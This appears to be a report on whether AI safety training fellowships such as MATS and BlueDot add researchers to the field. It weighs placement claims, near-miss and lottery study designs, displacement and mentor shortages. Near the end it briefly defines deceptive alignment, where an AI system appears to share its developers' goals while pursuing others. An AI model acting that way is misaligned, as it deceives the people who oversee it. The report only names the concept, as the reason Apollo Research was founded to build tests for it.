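She found the highest placement rates in the least detailed documents. LASR Labs, a fellowship in London, said in its recruitment posts that 90 per cent of its alumni had gone on to work in AI safety or security. The Talos Fellowship reported a rate of 70 per cent (58 of 83) in an appeal for donations. Neither had published an impact report. BlueDot, which has raised $35 million, now states that 25 per cent of its graduates find impactful roles within six months, without defining "impactful" or giving the number of graduates. This is less informative than what it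 published about its 2022 course.

AI Safety Camp, one of the least-funded of the 17 programmes, was the only one to commission an outside assessment and publish it in full. Ryan Kidd of MATS thought the Camp did so because it was struggling to raise money, and that better-funded programmes had less reason to. He also said that Coefficient Giving had investigated the impact of MATS in detail several times without publishing the results. The audit shows how little outsiders can check, but funders may know much more. Nobody outside Coefficient Giving can tell whether its investigations included a comparison group.

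Jack S, the programme director of ML4Good, said that the audit had led the organisation to release an impact assessment it had previously used only in a funding application. The assessment includes the survey's response rate, the full cost per outcome, the main caveats and an attempt to estimate outcomes for alumni who did not reply. ML4Good chose its measures before it sent out the survey, so it couldn't pick the most flattering ones afterwards. It had no comparison group, but planned to include one for its next cohort. The assessment is more transparent than most, but it still can't be used to distinguish people whom the bootcamp brought into the field from people who would have entered it anyway.

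A comparison with applicants who narrowly missed a place would help with that, but would not show who else could have filled the posts that alumni took. Thomas-Walters found that none of the 17 programmes had published anything on this second question. The closest evidence she found was a report by 80,000 Hours of 15 cases in which it had suggested a candidate whom the employer was not otherwise considering.

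If each extra applicant adds two-thirds of a researcher to the field, as in the earlier example, the 5 to 10 new researchers that Holton and Yagudin expected from 100 participants would add only 3.3 to 6.7. The two middle cost estimates would rise from $12,000 and $30,000 to $18,000 and $45,000. If applicants are competing for a fixed number of posts, newly trained people add almost nothing unless they are better than those they displace.

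The number of fellows suggests such a queue exists. Weronika Żurek, who reviewed the field's talent shortages, estimated that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish research fellowships in 2026. At the growth rate McAleese found, the field would gain only about 130 technical FTEs that year. McAleese's count misses many researchers, and some fellows go into governance, replace people who leave, or do a second fellowship. But even if the true gain is three times as large, most of those fellows cannot be filling new technical posts.

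### Entering the field sooner

Kidd objects that MATS is not mainly for bringing in new people. In a reply to the Camp's assessment, he wrote that much of its impact comes from people who might have entered AI safety anyway but would have taken much longer to become competent. Without MATS, he thinks, they would apply for a grant, move to a city with other researchers and hope a mentor answered their emails. This fits the surveys, in which many fellows expected to do alignment research anyway but without a mentor.

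Bringing someone into the field a year early is worth something, but less than bringing in someone who would never have come. Suppose Priya, a software engineer, will start alignment research in a year whatever happens. If a fellowship lets her start now and she still stops on the same date, the field gains one year of her work. Someone who would never have come otherwise and stays for T years adds T years of work.

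Work done soon may be more valuable than work done later, especially if dangerous AI systems could arrive within a few years. A funder can allow for this with a discount factor, d, which is the value of a year's work that starts one year from now relative to the same work today. The new entrant's career is then worth

V = 1 + d + d² + … + d^(T−1)

years of work today. Priya's extra year comes at the start, so it is worth 1, and bringing her forward is worth 1/V of a new entrant.

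The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, discounted future work by 20 per cent a year (d = 0.8) in a model of what such programmes achieve. At that rate, ten years of work are worth about 4.5 years of work done today. Priya's extra year is worth 22 per cent of a new entrant's career, so bringing forward four or five people like her does as much good as adding one person for ten years.

| Years a new entrant would work | Value of one year's acceleration, no discount | With a 20% discount rate |
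|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% of a new entrant | 41% |
| 10 | 10% | 22% |
| 30 | 3% | 20% |

The comparison may favour acceleration more than this, because a complete newcomer needs training. If the newcomer takes three years to become useful, a 20 per cent discount rate cuts the value of the same ten years of work by about half. The people MATS accepts are usually much closer to doing useful research. If Priya is ready now, her extra year is worth about 44 per cent as much as a new entrant's ten years.

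BlueDot believes it helped the 85 people who already wanted to work in AI safety find suitable roles sooner, though it did not estimate by how much. If they started six months earlier on average, the time saved would be worth as much as nine or ten new entrants, assuming a 20 per cent discount rate and ten-year careers. Counting this acceleration would raise BlueDot's result from about 6 per cent of its intake to almost 9 per cent. The 85 would have to start slightly more than a year earlier on average to add as much as the 20 people who had shown no interest in the field when they applied.

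MATS has published some figures on how much it speeds up publication. In the 2024 survey, 10 per cent of alumni said that MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14 per cent by one to six months. If the first group gained nine months on average and the second three and a half, the average gain across all respondents was about six weeks. This does not include publications that would never have appeared without MATS, and publication dates are a poor measure of how quickly people become competent, which is the subject of Kidd's claim. Still, six weeks is far less than the year in Priya's example.

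Acceleration can also displace people. If Priya takes a post a year early that another qualified person would have filled, that person has to wait or work elsewhere, and the field gains little. It gains the full year only if the post would have stayed empty or if her research does not depend on an existing post. Many MATS alumni do such research, since 29 per cent of the 2024 respondents were working independently, but they need grants that could have supported somebody else.

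### Screening candidates for employers

Hiring from a fellowship can save an employer much of the work of finding good candidates. For summer 2026, MATS used a language model to remove applicants who clearly fell short, then scored the rest on research experience, technical ability and soft skills. About 600 applicants could then apply to individual mentors, who ranked them. By the end of the programme, a mentor had watched each fellow do research for twelve weeks, so an employer could learn far more from the mentor's assessment than from an interview.

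In the discussion of her audit, Thomas-Walters agreed that screening would be a real service even if programmes brought nobody new into the field. She suggested asking hiring managers what they would otherwise have spent on finding the same person. If a fellowship saves two weeks of a senior researcher's time on each hire, 50 hires save about two years of senior work, which is modest, but experienced people are hard to replace. The larger benefit may be better hiring decisions, especially for small groups that can't run a long selection process themselves.

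The benefit depends on how well the programme judges applicants. A fellowship that picks the wrong people gives them an advantage over better candidates each time they apply for a job, and an employer that relies on the fellowship's judgement may never look at the others. Even people who are ready to start work then have more reason to do a fellowship first, which would delay their entry into the field.

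Rejecting applicants can also do harm. One alumnus of AI Safety Camp said it had helped him mainly by encouraging him, and guessed that perhaps a quarter of his cohort needed that encouragement. He thought rejection mostly hurt applicants who are unsure of themselves and feel they need permission to enter the field. MATS rejected about 2,080 people in the summer of 2026. If only 1 per cent of them would have become safety researchers but gave up because they were rejected, the field would lose about 20 people. BlueDot's figures suggest that 6 per cent of the people on its own course would never have entered the field without it. If the same were true of the 120 people MATS accepted, the field would gain about seven.

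## Comparing accepted and rejected applicants

A fellowship that accepts one applicant in twenty also has a record of the applicants it narrowly rejected. What they do next is probably the best available evidence of what the fellows would have done without the fellowship. Thomas-Walters's audit found no programme that had published a comparison of the two groups, and Thomas-Walters proposed in 2026 that programmes make one from their old application scores.

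### The gap at the cutoff

Suppose a fellowship scores applications out of 100 and accepts everyone with 70 or more. An applicant who gets 70 is probably no better than one who gets 69, because a different reviewer could easily have reversed the order. But only the first gets a place. If people just above the line are much more likely to be working on AI safety later, the fellowship is probably the reason. Economists call this method regression discontinuity, and the quantity it estimates is

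effect = share in the field just above the cutoff − share in the field just below it

If 60 per cent of applicants just above the fellowship's admission cutoff end up in the field, compared with 40 per cent of those just below it, the fellowship raises a borderline applicant's chance of entering the field by 20 percentage points. The fellowship might truthfully advertise a placement rate of 80 per cent, since its best fellows do better than its borderline ones, but 40 per cent of the applicants it narrowly rejected entered the field without its help.

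Outcomes usually improve steadily with the score, so comparing everyone in the 70s with everyone in the 60s would mistake some of the applicants' talent for an effect of the fellowship. To avoid this, an analyst fits a line to the outcomes on each side of the cutoff and measures the gap between the lines at the cutoff. The method fails if reviewers raise the scores of applicants they favour to get them in, so the analyst should also check whether unusually many people scored exactly 70, and whether applicants just above and just below the cutoff had similar experience when they applied.

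Thomas-Walters suggested full-time work on AI safety 18 months after the decision as the main outcome, with publications as a secondary one. The programme should publish this choice before anyone looks at the data. Otherwise it could try 12, 18 and 24 months and report whichever looks best. LinkedIn, team pages and conference proceedings show where most people ended up, so the study needs no survey. Whoever classifies the jobs should not know who was accepted, so the fellowship must first be removed from each CV. A fellow who studies the reliability of language models may call this safety work while a rejected applicant with the same job does not, so classifying people by their own labels could exaggerate the effect.

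Applicants supplied their details for a selection decision, not for a study of their careers. A programme would need their consent or a documented legal justification to use old data for such a study, and could add a consent tick box to future application forms.

Selection is often messier than a single cutoff. The score that decided which 600 or so applicants could approach MATS's mentors in summer 2026 looks like a convenient one to use. For the track in experimental research, MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* defines it as

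score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

But crossing the line hardly changed anyone's chance of becoming a fellow, because mentors almost never ranked the weakest scorers who got through, as MATS found. When a cutoff changes the chance of a place without settling it, the analyst has to divide one jump by another:

effect of taking part = jump in outcome / jump in participation

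If passing the cutoff raises an applicant's chance of taking part by 50 percentage points and their chance of later safety work by 10, then taking part raises the chance of safety work by 20 percentage points (10 divided by 0.5). At the MATS cutoff, the jump in participation is close to zero, so dividing by it would give a meaningless answer.

A better comparison would be between the last person on each mentor's own ranking who received an offer and the first who did not. MATS put 63 people on a waiting list that summer, so there are runners-up to study. But it has about 100 mentors for its 120 or so fellows, so many mentors take only one or two, and a mentor's last choice is often also their first. That person may really be stronger than the runner-up. However, MATS found that the information in applications explained only 8, 34 and 26 per cent of the variation in mentors' later ratings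 of fellows in three earlier cohorts, so being one place higher in a ranking is probably a weak predictor of who will do better research.

### Drawing lots for the last places

A lottery avoids most of these difficulties. A programme with 120 places could give 100 to the applicants its mentors most want, then draw lots among the next 40 for the remaining 20. Because chance decides who wins, the analyst can compare winners and losers directly, without fitting lines or assuming that reviewers didn't adjust the scores. The analyst must still keep everyone in the group the draw assigned them to, including winners who turn the place down, because people who decline may differ from those who accept.

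However, a programme can only use a lottery to study future cohorts. If outcomes were measured after 18 months, a draw held in January 2027 would produce its first results in the summer of 2028, whereas a study of old scores could begin with applicants rejected years ago. Applicants might also resent losing a place to chance. One participant in the discussion of the audit suggested announcing the draw in advance and giving the losers a certificate showing that they had met the standard. According to IFP, an American think tank, the UK's Metascience Unit has produced evidence on awarding research grants partly at random.

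### How many applicants a study needs

A small study can easily miss a real effect. By convention, researchers accept a 5 per cent risk of finding a difference where there is none, and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting one that exists. If shares p₁ and p₂ of two equal groups end up in the field, the number of people each group needs is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 comes from the two error rates and is approximately (1.96 + 0.84)². Distinguishing 60 per cent from 40 per cent requires about 95 people in each group (7.85 × 0.48 / 0.04). Halving the difference between the two percentages roughly quadruples the number required.

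| Share in the field, accepted and rejected | People needed in each group | Cohorts needed if each lottery has 20 winners and 20 losers |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 95 | 5 |
| 70% and 60% | about 350 | 18 |
| 56% and 50% | about 1,080 | 55 |

The last row is there because about 6 per cent of the people on BlueDot's course seemed to be in the field as a result of it. If fellowships change careers that rarely, no single programme will have enough data to prove that it changes any.

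Most programmes are also much smaller than MATS. ARENA, a machine learning bootcamp, takes about 30 people at a time, and LASR Labs takes 12 to 16. LASR Labs would need six to eight cohorts to reach 95 even if all its fellows were borderline cases. The figures in the table are for a lottery, and a regression discontinuity needs more people, often several times as many, because it has to estimate the trend on each side of the cutoff as well as the gap.

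A programme that compared 30 accepted applicants with 30 rejected ones might find 60 per cent of the accepted group and 50 per cent of the rejected group in the field. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference would run from about −15 to +35 percentage points. That range includes both no benefit and a very large one, so the result would not be evidence that the programme doesn't work.

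Thomas-Walters therefore recommended pooling data from several programmes. An analyst would measure each applicant's distance from their own programme's cutoff, then compare everyone just above with everyone just below. If ten programmes each contributed ten people on each side of the cutoff, a simple comparison could detect a 20-point effect after one round of applications and a 10-point effect after four. But the result would be an average, which could hide one excellent programme and several useless ones. The programmes would also have to agree on what counts as working in AI safety and share enough data to identify people who had applied to more than one. Kairos, an organisation that supports AI safety training, is building a database of programme participants and job applicants who consent to share their information, which could make this easier.

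### What near-miss studies of scientists found

Science funders have run enough large competitions to make such comparisons possible. In *The Matthew effect in science funding*, Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) studied a Dutch grant of €250,000 for recent PhD graduates. The funder awarded grants strictly in order of score, so the researchers could compare applicants one or two places above the cutoff with those one or two places below it. Over the next eight years, excluding the first award, the narrow winners received more than twice as much grant money as the narrow losers, a difference of about €180,000. Twenty-six per cent of the narrow winners won a midcareer grant, compared with 10 per cent of the narrow losers. By 2018, 10 to 16 years after the competition, 28 per cent of the narrow winners were full professors, compared with 19 per cent of the narrow losers.

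Part of the gap arose because only 40 per cent of the losers applied for the midcareer grant, compared with 59 per cent of the winners, although the losers were no more likely to have left academia or the country. Bol and colleagues found no jump in publications or citations at the cutoff. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* similarly reports that winners of British awards went on to receive more research income than comparable losers but did not publish more or attract more citations.

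This is discouraging for a funder who wants a larger field. The Dutch grant clearly helped its winners. But the later grants came from competitions that would have funded someone anyway, so much of what the narrow winners gained would probably have gone to other scientists.

The Dutch effect may also be unusually large. Across 14 programmes run by six funders in Europe and North America, 26 per cent of successful early-career applicants won a later grant from the same funder, compared with 15 per cent of rejected ones. Among the roughly 1,700 applicants closest to the funding cutoff, the figures were 20 and 18 per cent. Most of the 11-point gap therefore arose because the winners were already stronger applicants, and the remaining 2-point gap could be due to chance, even with 1,700 people. Selection may explain just as much of the placement rates of AI safety fellowships.

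In *The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity*, Jacob and Lefgren (2011) studied all applications for NIH postdoctoral fellowships from 1980 to 2000. They found that a fellowship led to about one extra publication over the next five years, an increase of 20 per cent. In a companion article on standard NIH research grants, worth about $1.7 million each, they again found about one extra publication, but this was an increase of only 7 per cent for these more established scientists. They suggested that scientists who were refused an NIH grant shifted to another source of funding.

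Something similar probably happens in AI safety. A person whom MATS narrowly rejects may get into LASR Labs instead, or reapply and join the next cohort. If accepted and rejected applicants then do equally well, MATS adds little as long as the other programmes exist, but closing all of them could still harm the field. People without an alternative can fare much worse. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) examined laboratories that depended on a single major NIH grant. When that funding lapsed for more than 30 days, their staff became 3 percentage points more likely not to be working in the United States, a rise of 40 per cent.

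The NIH fellowships are the closest parallel to a mentored programme in AI safety, and researchers disagree about how to study them. In *The Impact of Postdoctoral Fellowships on a Future Independent Career*, Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues (2018) objected to Jacob and Lefgren's use of a cutoff because about one decision in eight did not follow the order of the scores. NIH staff also considered the quality of the training offered and their own institute's priorities. Heggeness and colleagues instead matched fellows with unsuccessful applicants who had similar scores or backgrounds. They estimated that a fellowship raised the chance of later winning NIH research funding by 6.3 to 8.2 percentage points.

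Matching can only allow for differences that appear in the data. NIH staff read whole applications and pushed for their favourites in meetings, so they may well have noticed promise that a score and a few background facts do not capture. Heggeness and colleagues, however, argued that staff could not see anything about applicants that was missing from the data. Unrecorded differences would be a bigger problem for MATS, because its mentors make the final choice.

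In another NIH study, Wang and colleagues compared junior scientists who narrowly won grants with those who narrowly missed them. Physics World reported that those who missed were 13 per cent more likely to disappear from the NIH system over ten years. Yet those who stayed and applied again wrote more highly cited papers than the winners. Rejection may have made them better scientists, but it is at least as likely that the weaker ones gave up and the stronger ones remained. It therefore matters to follow every applicant, because comparing MATS alumni only with rejected applicants who are still in the field could make the alumni look worse than they are.

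### The dispute over randomising

Ryan Kidd of MATS replied to the audit, objecting mainly to another participant's proposal to run one MATS admissions round as a randomised trial. He expects AI to match human abilities within a few years, so he thinks every cohort matters and that even slightly weaker fellows could do lasting harm by wasting the best mentors' time. Mentors volunteer that time, and Kidd regards them, rather than the fellows, as MATS's main client. They choose whom to supervise, and MATS cannot make them take someone they do not want. The trial's results would also arrive late, because the outcomes he values most, such as new research organisations and leading roles, typically take 6 to 18 months to appear.

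Thomas-Walters answered that this urgency is a reason to study past applicants. Such a study would not change who gets a place or require mentors to accept anyone. It would also involve little waiting, since applicants for winter 2023–24 received their decisions about three years ago. In response to Kidd's point that MATS mainly speeds people up, she noted that the study could also compare how long accepted and rejected applicants took to find their first safety job.

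Kidd's point about mentors is a good argument against randomising a whole cohort, but a weaker one against a lottery for the last few places. However, if a mentor has only one place to offer, even that lottery would decide their whole intake. Perhaps the most MATS could do is ask mentors who are undecided between two applicants to choose at random, which would produce a few very clean comparisons each year.

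He also doubted that the answer would be very useful to MATS. It would be more useful to a donor deciding whether to fund 140 fellows instead of 120, because the extra 20 would come from just below the current cutoff, where both designs measure the effect.

As the proponent of the trial pointed out, a programme could analyse its old scores privately and publish the result only if it was flattering. A public lottery does not have this weakness. Registering the analysis plan in advance would help, as long as the programme had not already looked at the data.

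A comparison at the cutoff also leaves out the strongest participants. Someone who has worked with ML4Good thought that the best three participants in a group of 15 often have more impact than the other 12 combined. Kidd cited Marius Hobbhahn's statement that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, would not exist without MATS. If one fellow in a cohort founds an organisation that employs dozens of people, the careers of borderline applicants are very weak evidence of the programme's total effect.

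Thomas-Walters replied that the most impressive applicants are also the most likely to enter the field without help, so the programme may make more difference to borderline ones. That is plausible, but accepting the most impressive applicants could still do more good. Suppose an outstanding applicant would do as much good as 20 ordinary researchers, and a fellowship raises their chance of entering the field from 90 to 95 per cent. The expected gain is 0.05 × 20, or one ordinary researcher. For a borderline applicant whose chance rises from 40 to 60 per cent, the gain is only 0.2 of an ordinary researcher. The gains would be equal if the outstanding applicant's chance rose by just one percentage point, from 90 to 91 per cent, and detecting a change that small would take about 13,500 people in each group.

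The objection also depends on programmes being able to recognise outstanding people when they apply. A senior researcher reviewing 60 junior AI safety researchers found that he or she had at first rated the two who later did best as "somewhat above average" and "below average". If that is typical, some people who later excel are close to the cutoff when they apply, where a pooled study would include them. In the ML4Good contributor's experience, however, participants who had barely got in were almost never among the best. Both observations are informal, and two people are far too few to show how often selection goes wrong.

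### Whether someone else would have filled the post

Comparing accepted and rejected applicants can show whether a fellowship changed their careers, but not whether it enlarged the field. Suppose 190 applicants are competing for 95 AI safety posts, which employers would fill from this group with or without the fellowship. A lottery gives fellowships to half of the applicants, and 18 months later 57 of those accepted and 38 of those rejected are working in AI safety. The difference is 20 percentage points, so the fellowship appears to have added 19 people to the field. But without it, the same 95 posts would have been filled, with about half going to each group, so the fellowship changed only who got them.

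In this example, the rejected applicants do worse than they would have if the fellowship had never existed, because the accepted applicants take some of the jobs they would have got. A larger study would only estimate the same misleading 20 points more precisely.

Finding out what would have happened to the posts requires asking the employers. Thomas-Walters suggested asking hiring managers, when they fill a post, who the other finalists were and what they would have done if the successful candidate had not applied. They might have hired the runner-up, advertised again or left the post empty. It would also help to ask how the runner-up scored in the same interviews, and to check a year later whether that person had found other safety work.

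If employers would have left a fifth of the posts empty and filled the rest with people who were just as good, the fellowship's gain would fall from 19 extra people to about four. Any displaced runner-up who took another safety post that would otherwise have stayed vacant would add to that number. Employers' answers can't replace the comparison of applicants, because a manager who would have left a post empty still doesn't know whether the person they hired would otherwise have done safety research elsewhere.

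Managers who have just chosen someone are likely to overrate the gap between that person and the runner-up, so the survey should collect their rankings before they make the offer. Managers may also be reluctant to discuss unsuccessful candidates, though they could give the scores without the names.

Employers' records could more easily show which kinds of post are hard to fill. The measures Thomas-Walters listed are how long vacancies stay open, how often employers readvertise them, how many people apply for each hire and why searches fail. A participant in the discussion who runs a careers course proposed checking whether employers fill such posts faster, or with better people, once a programme's alumni start to apply. That would come closer to measuring what a programme adds, but it would require years of hiring data from organisations that may hire only a few people a year.

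Some alumni had no competitors for their post because nobody had planned to create it. If the alumnus is an independent researcher on a grant, the survey should go to the grantmaker. If the alumnus founded an organisation, as Hobbhahn did, the survey should ask its early donors whether they would otherwise have funded researchers elsewhere.

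## The shortage of senior researchers and mentors

People who have just finished a fellowship can usually run experiments, but they may not know which ones are worth running or when to give up on an idea. Most researchers learn this from a more experienced colleague who has time to teach them. If there are too few such colleagues, a grant that trains more newcomers will add few researchers, because employers will not hire people nobody can supervise.

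### What employers told MATS

In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the people they needed and why they had trouble hiring them. The interviewees worked at AI companies, nonprofits, think tanks, government bodies and for-profit safety firms. MATS chose these organisations from its own knowledge of the field. Most of the interviews were about technical work. John Teichman conducted all of them and wrote the report.

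He found that technical organisations are short of senior people who can supervise others. Each senior researcher can take on only a few juniors before the quality of the mentoring falls, even if there is money for more. Employers therefore look for people who can set their own direction and contribute straight away. They feel they can't risk a bad hire, so they rely on having worked with a candidate or on a trusted colleague's recommendation. Fellowships help employers assess candidates, but employers said that three months is often too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who does well only under close supervision. Some larger organisations had people who could supervise, but internal headcount limits stopped them from hiring.

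MATS describes the report as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study, and doesn't say how many interviewees mentioned supervision. It was also asking for donations when it published the report. But the main finding does little to support that request, because training more juniors is worth less if nobody can supervise them afterwards.

The interviewees expected AI to make junior researchers harder to place. Senior engineers got more out of AI tools because they could tell when a program was badly designed, whereas juniors often accepted poor code that somebody later had to rewrite. Employers thought they would need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years. If they hire fewer juniors, they will also train fewer potential supervisors. But AI could ease the shortage by giving juniors some of the feedback they now get from a mentor, so that each mentor could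 take on more juniors. Teichman hadn't formally checked how well the predictions in MATS's previous report, from 2024, had held up.

### Thousands of fellows

Weronika Żurek, who was new to the field, based her April 2026 review of its talent shortages on what organisations had published about hiring over roughly the previous three years. She concluded that the field had plenty of young researchers but too few senior ones who could mentor them. She estimated 2,000 to 2,500 research fellows for 2026 and reported that many programmes accepted fewer than 3 per cent of applicants. Her review relies on the MATS interviews for much of its account of senior researchers, so it doesn't independently confirm them. Żurek warned that a few organisations, including MATS, had written most of the material she used.

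Her figure for fellows overstates the number of people looking for a first technical job. The same estimate appears in *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers* (2026), a post by Kairos and the research centre Constellation. According to the post, the estimate covers 20 programmes and is partly extrapolated from data that end in late 2024. These include governance fellowships, AI Safety Camp and SPAR, a remote programme that people can do part-time. SPAR alone accepted about 300 people in one round in 2025.

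Low acceptance rates can also mislead, because people apply to several programmes. Suppose 1,000 people all apply to the same ten fellowships, each with 30 places. Each fellowship accepts 3 per cent of its applicants, but 300 people, or 30 per cent, get in somewhere if nobody takes two places. Żurek also found that some fellowships had left places unfilled. Either too few applicants met their standards, or the fellowships were choosing badly among the thousands who applied.

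### How supervision limits the number of researchers

Suppose the field has 600 technical researchers, about as many as McAleese counted in 2025, that a quarter of them can supervise, and that each supervisor takes two juniors. Then

places for juniors = 600 × 0.25 × 2 = 300

The field consists of 150 supervisors, 300 juniors and 150 people who work independently but supervise nobody. If juniors need supervision for two years, 150 places open for new juniors each year, whether 200 or 2,000 people finish fellowships.

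Now suppose a new employer hires ten of the supervisors and gives them research jobs with no juniors. The field loses 20 junior places, and if the juniors who held them leave, it shrinks from 600 people to 580, even though the new employer can truthfully report that it employs ten safety researchers. The supervisors' old employers can't replace them with newcomers, because newcomers can't supervise. In the earlier examples, displacement could at worst cancel the gain from a hire, but here the field loses two people for every supervisor the new employer takes. The loss would disappear if one in seven of the remaining 140 supervisors took a third junior, though the quality of supervision might fall somewhat.

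A grant could instead turn ten researchers into supervisors, for example by paying for management training and giving them time to supervise. If the ten had been working independently and take on two people each, the field gains 20 places. If they had been juniors under supervision, they also free the ten places they occupied, so 30 newcomers can enter.

| Change | Supervisors | Places for juniors | Size of the field once all places are full |
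|---|---|---|---|
| None | 150 | 300 | 600 |
| Ten supervisors stop supervising | 140 | 280 | 580 |
| Ten independent researchers start supervising | 160 | 320 | 620 |
| Ten juniors become supervisors | 160 | 320 | 630 |

The grant would not pay the newcomers. At the $250,000 each used in earlier examples, 20 of them would cost $5 million a year. The new supervisors would also have less time for their own research. If each newcomer needs a day of supervision a week, supervising 20 would take as much time as four full-time researchers work.

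The number of supervisors also limits how fast the field can grow. A field with 150 supervisors needs about 32 more to grow by 21 per cent in a year with the same proportions. If a tenth of the existing supervisors leave, it needs another 15 to replace them, for a total of 47, or about one for every six juniors. Nobody seems to have measured how many juniors become supervisors each year, or how many people a typical safety researcher can supervise.

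### Rival explanations of the shortage

The number of juniors at work can't exceed the number of people able to do the job, the number of posts with funding, or the number of places with a supervisor. Whichever is smallest sets the limit:

juniors at work = min(able people, funded posts, supervised places)

Disagreements about what is holding the field back are mostly about which of these is smallest. Each answer leads to different predictions about vacancies, applicants and pay.

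| What is scarce | Vacancies | Applicants | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Able people | Funded posts stay open | Few could do the job | Rises |
| Money | Few posts, which fill quickly | Many could do the job | Flat or falling |
| Supervision | Few junior posts, even at employers with money; senior posts stay open | Many able juniors, few able seniors | Flat or falling for juniors, rising for seniors |

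A junior applicant can't tell a shortage of money from a shortage of supervisors, because either way there are many good candidates for few posts. Telling the two shortages apart requires knowing whether employers have money they can't spend and whether they struggle to fill senior posts.

### Too many juniors for the posts available

Marius Hobbhahn, who had recently founded Apollo Research, estimated in *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023) that there were 2 to 20 times as many capable people as places for them. He based this on his own hiring and on the people he had seen other organisations reject, and admitted that he had no solid method. The low figure counts only people who could contribute within a month of starting, while the high figure includes those who would need up to half a year and a decent mentor. By his estimate, then, most of the unused talent needed supervision.

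Later evidence also suggests a surplus of junior researchers. Kairos and Constellation report that research posts at the organisations they know attract dozens of qualified applicants. *AI safety undervalues founders* (Kidd, 2025) reports that applications to MATS were growing 1.8-fold a year, while the number of researchers in the field grew only 1.25-fold. If both rates continued for three years, the number of applications per researcher would triple.

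Junior pay has fallen too. MATS cut its stipend from $50 to $40 an hour before summer 2023 and later to $30, as Kidd explains in *All of Ryan Kidd's Comments + Replies*. The summer 2026 stipend was about $31 an hour for a 40-hour week. Lower stipends are what one would expect if applicants were plentiful, but they are weak evidence of it. MATS made the first cut to support more fellows, and Kidd defends paying less than technology internships do because it deters people who mainly want money. Stipends also differ from salaries, and nobody seems to have published figures on how junior salaries in the field have changed.

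The evidence on applicants is strong enough to reject the idea that the field has too few capable juniors, unless "capable" means able to work without supervision. The employers MATS interviewed did mean roughly that, so the applicants they consider unqualified may be the same people Hobbhahn would call wasted talent.

It is harder to tell whether juniors lack posts because money is short or because supervision is. Hobbhahn thought the field was underfunded. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy replied that her employer wanted to spend more on AI safety, but that she was the only person there who mainly funded technical research and she couldn't assess all the plausible proposals. Money has become more plentiful since then. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that its total giving, across all causes, rose by more than half in 2025. But *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked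 on grantmakers* (2026), a recruitment notice for Coefficient Giving's AI teams, describes much the same problem as Cotra did. It predicts that each new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, money that would usually sit in an account otherwise.

A group waiting to hire can't use money that a funder has no time to give away, and more donations would only add to the unspent money. Żurek cites an estimate that the whole field has only 30 to 60 grantmakers. A grantmaker told her that recruiting more is difficult because senior people are usually too valuable in their current jobs. Grantmaking therefore competes with supervision for some of the same people.

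Luke Muehlhauser (2025) wrote in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* that Coefficient Giving and other funders got no promising applications for most of the activities they would like to support. Several of his examples concern policy, so this doesn't show that technical groups have all the money they can use. Teichman's interviews are better evidence on that point, because some employers told him that supervision limited their hiring even when they had funding. The clearest test would be to ask every technical group how much of its salary budget it left unspent last year, and why.

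### Whether experienced people are really scarce

Most accounts agree that there are too few able senior researchers, but the evidence is largely testimony from employers. No one seems to have published how long senior posts stay open or how fast senior pay is rising, so two of the three predictions remain untested.

MATS's own records don't fit a simple shortage of mentors. Applications to mentor were growing 2.2-fold a year, faster than applications to become a fellow. MATS had 115 prospective mentors for summer 2025, and it accepted only 27 per cent of those who applied to mentor for winter 2026.

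Many of those people may have been poor mentors. In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, the mentors who gave fellows less value were generally those with little time or experience. Mentoring a fellow for three months is also a much smaller commitment than managing an employee. But standards for mentors can also be too high. Kidd recalls that when he first asked Neel Nanda to mentor for MATS, Nanda had relatively few papers and, as far as Kidd could tell, no significant mentoring experience. Kidd now considers Nanda, a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, one of the field's most influential mentors. However, Kidd is more likely to recall a choice that worked out, and one success is weak evidence of how the average untested mentor would do.

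Hobbhahn similarly argued for letting less experienced people try mentoring. He thought many fairly junior safety researchers would be good mentors, some because they had managed people in earlier careers. He also argued that many of the best potential mentors worked at large AI companies, where they had good colleagues, high pay and little reason to take on newcomers. If he is right, the field has more potential mentors than it uses, and a donor could increase the number of places for newcomers by paying for experienced researchers' time.

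Another way to find supervisors is to recruit people who already supervise in other fields. *Industrializing a small field* (2026) argues that AI safety funders wait for applications when they should approach established academics and pay whole research groups to change their focus. If ten professors each moved two doctoral students onto AI safety, the field would gain 20 juniors with supervisors, and no safety group would lose anyone. The professors would have to learn the subject first, and the studies of scientists who change direction suggest that moving them is expensive and that their early work will suffer. The evidence that funders neglect this approach is thin. The main example is two cryptographers, Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell. Research on AI verification has borrowed their ideas, and there is no public sign that a safety funder has contacted them, though funders could have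 done so privately.

Kairos and Constellation think the worst shortage is of people who don't do research, such as programme managers and chiefs of staff. They report that these jobs often attract hundreds of applicants, of whom only zero to five meet the core requirements. They estimated that about 300 people would finish fellowships for non-research roles in 2026. Their post advertised a new programme for these people, and its figures on applicants come from their own experience and anecdotes. But their argument fits the supervision model. A research lead who no longer has to handle contracts and recruitment may have time to supervise another junior, so hiring one good manager could create several places for researchers.

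### New organisations as a source of posts

If existing employers can't grow fast enough, founders can create new ones. Hobbhahn argued that the field would lose little from this, because many of the people who joined a new group would otherwise not work on AI safety at all. If a group failed, its members could take what they had learned to another organisation. He proposed that funders offer groups of up to five people $100,000 to $300,000 each to do research together for about a year.

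His own organisation, Apollo Research, is the best-known example. Hobbhahn was already doing some safety research on a grant when he paused his doctorate and joined MATS in early 2023. There he concluded that the biggest problem was deceptive alignment, in which an AI system appears to share its developers' goals while pursuing others, and that nobody was building tests for it. He started Apollo to build them. In Bergal (2026), *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, he says Apollo needed MATS because the programme gave him time to develop a research agenda and introduced him to good early colleagues. In his testimonial on MATS's *Marius Hobbhahn* page, he adds that starting an organisation is hard partly because the founding members need to know and trust each other.

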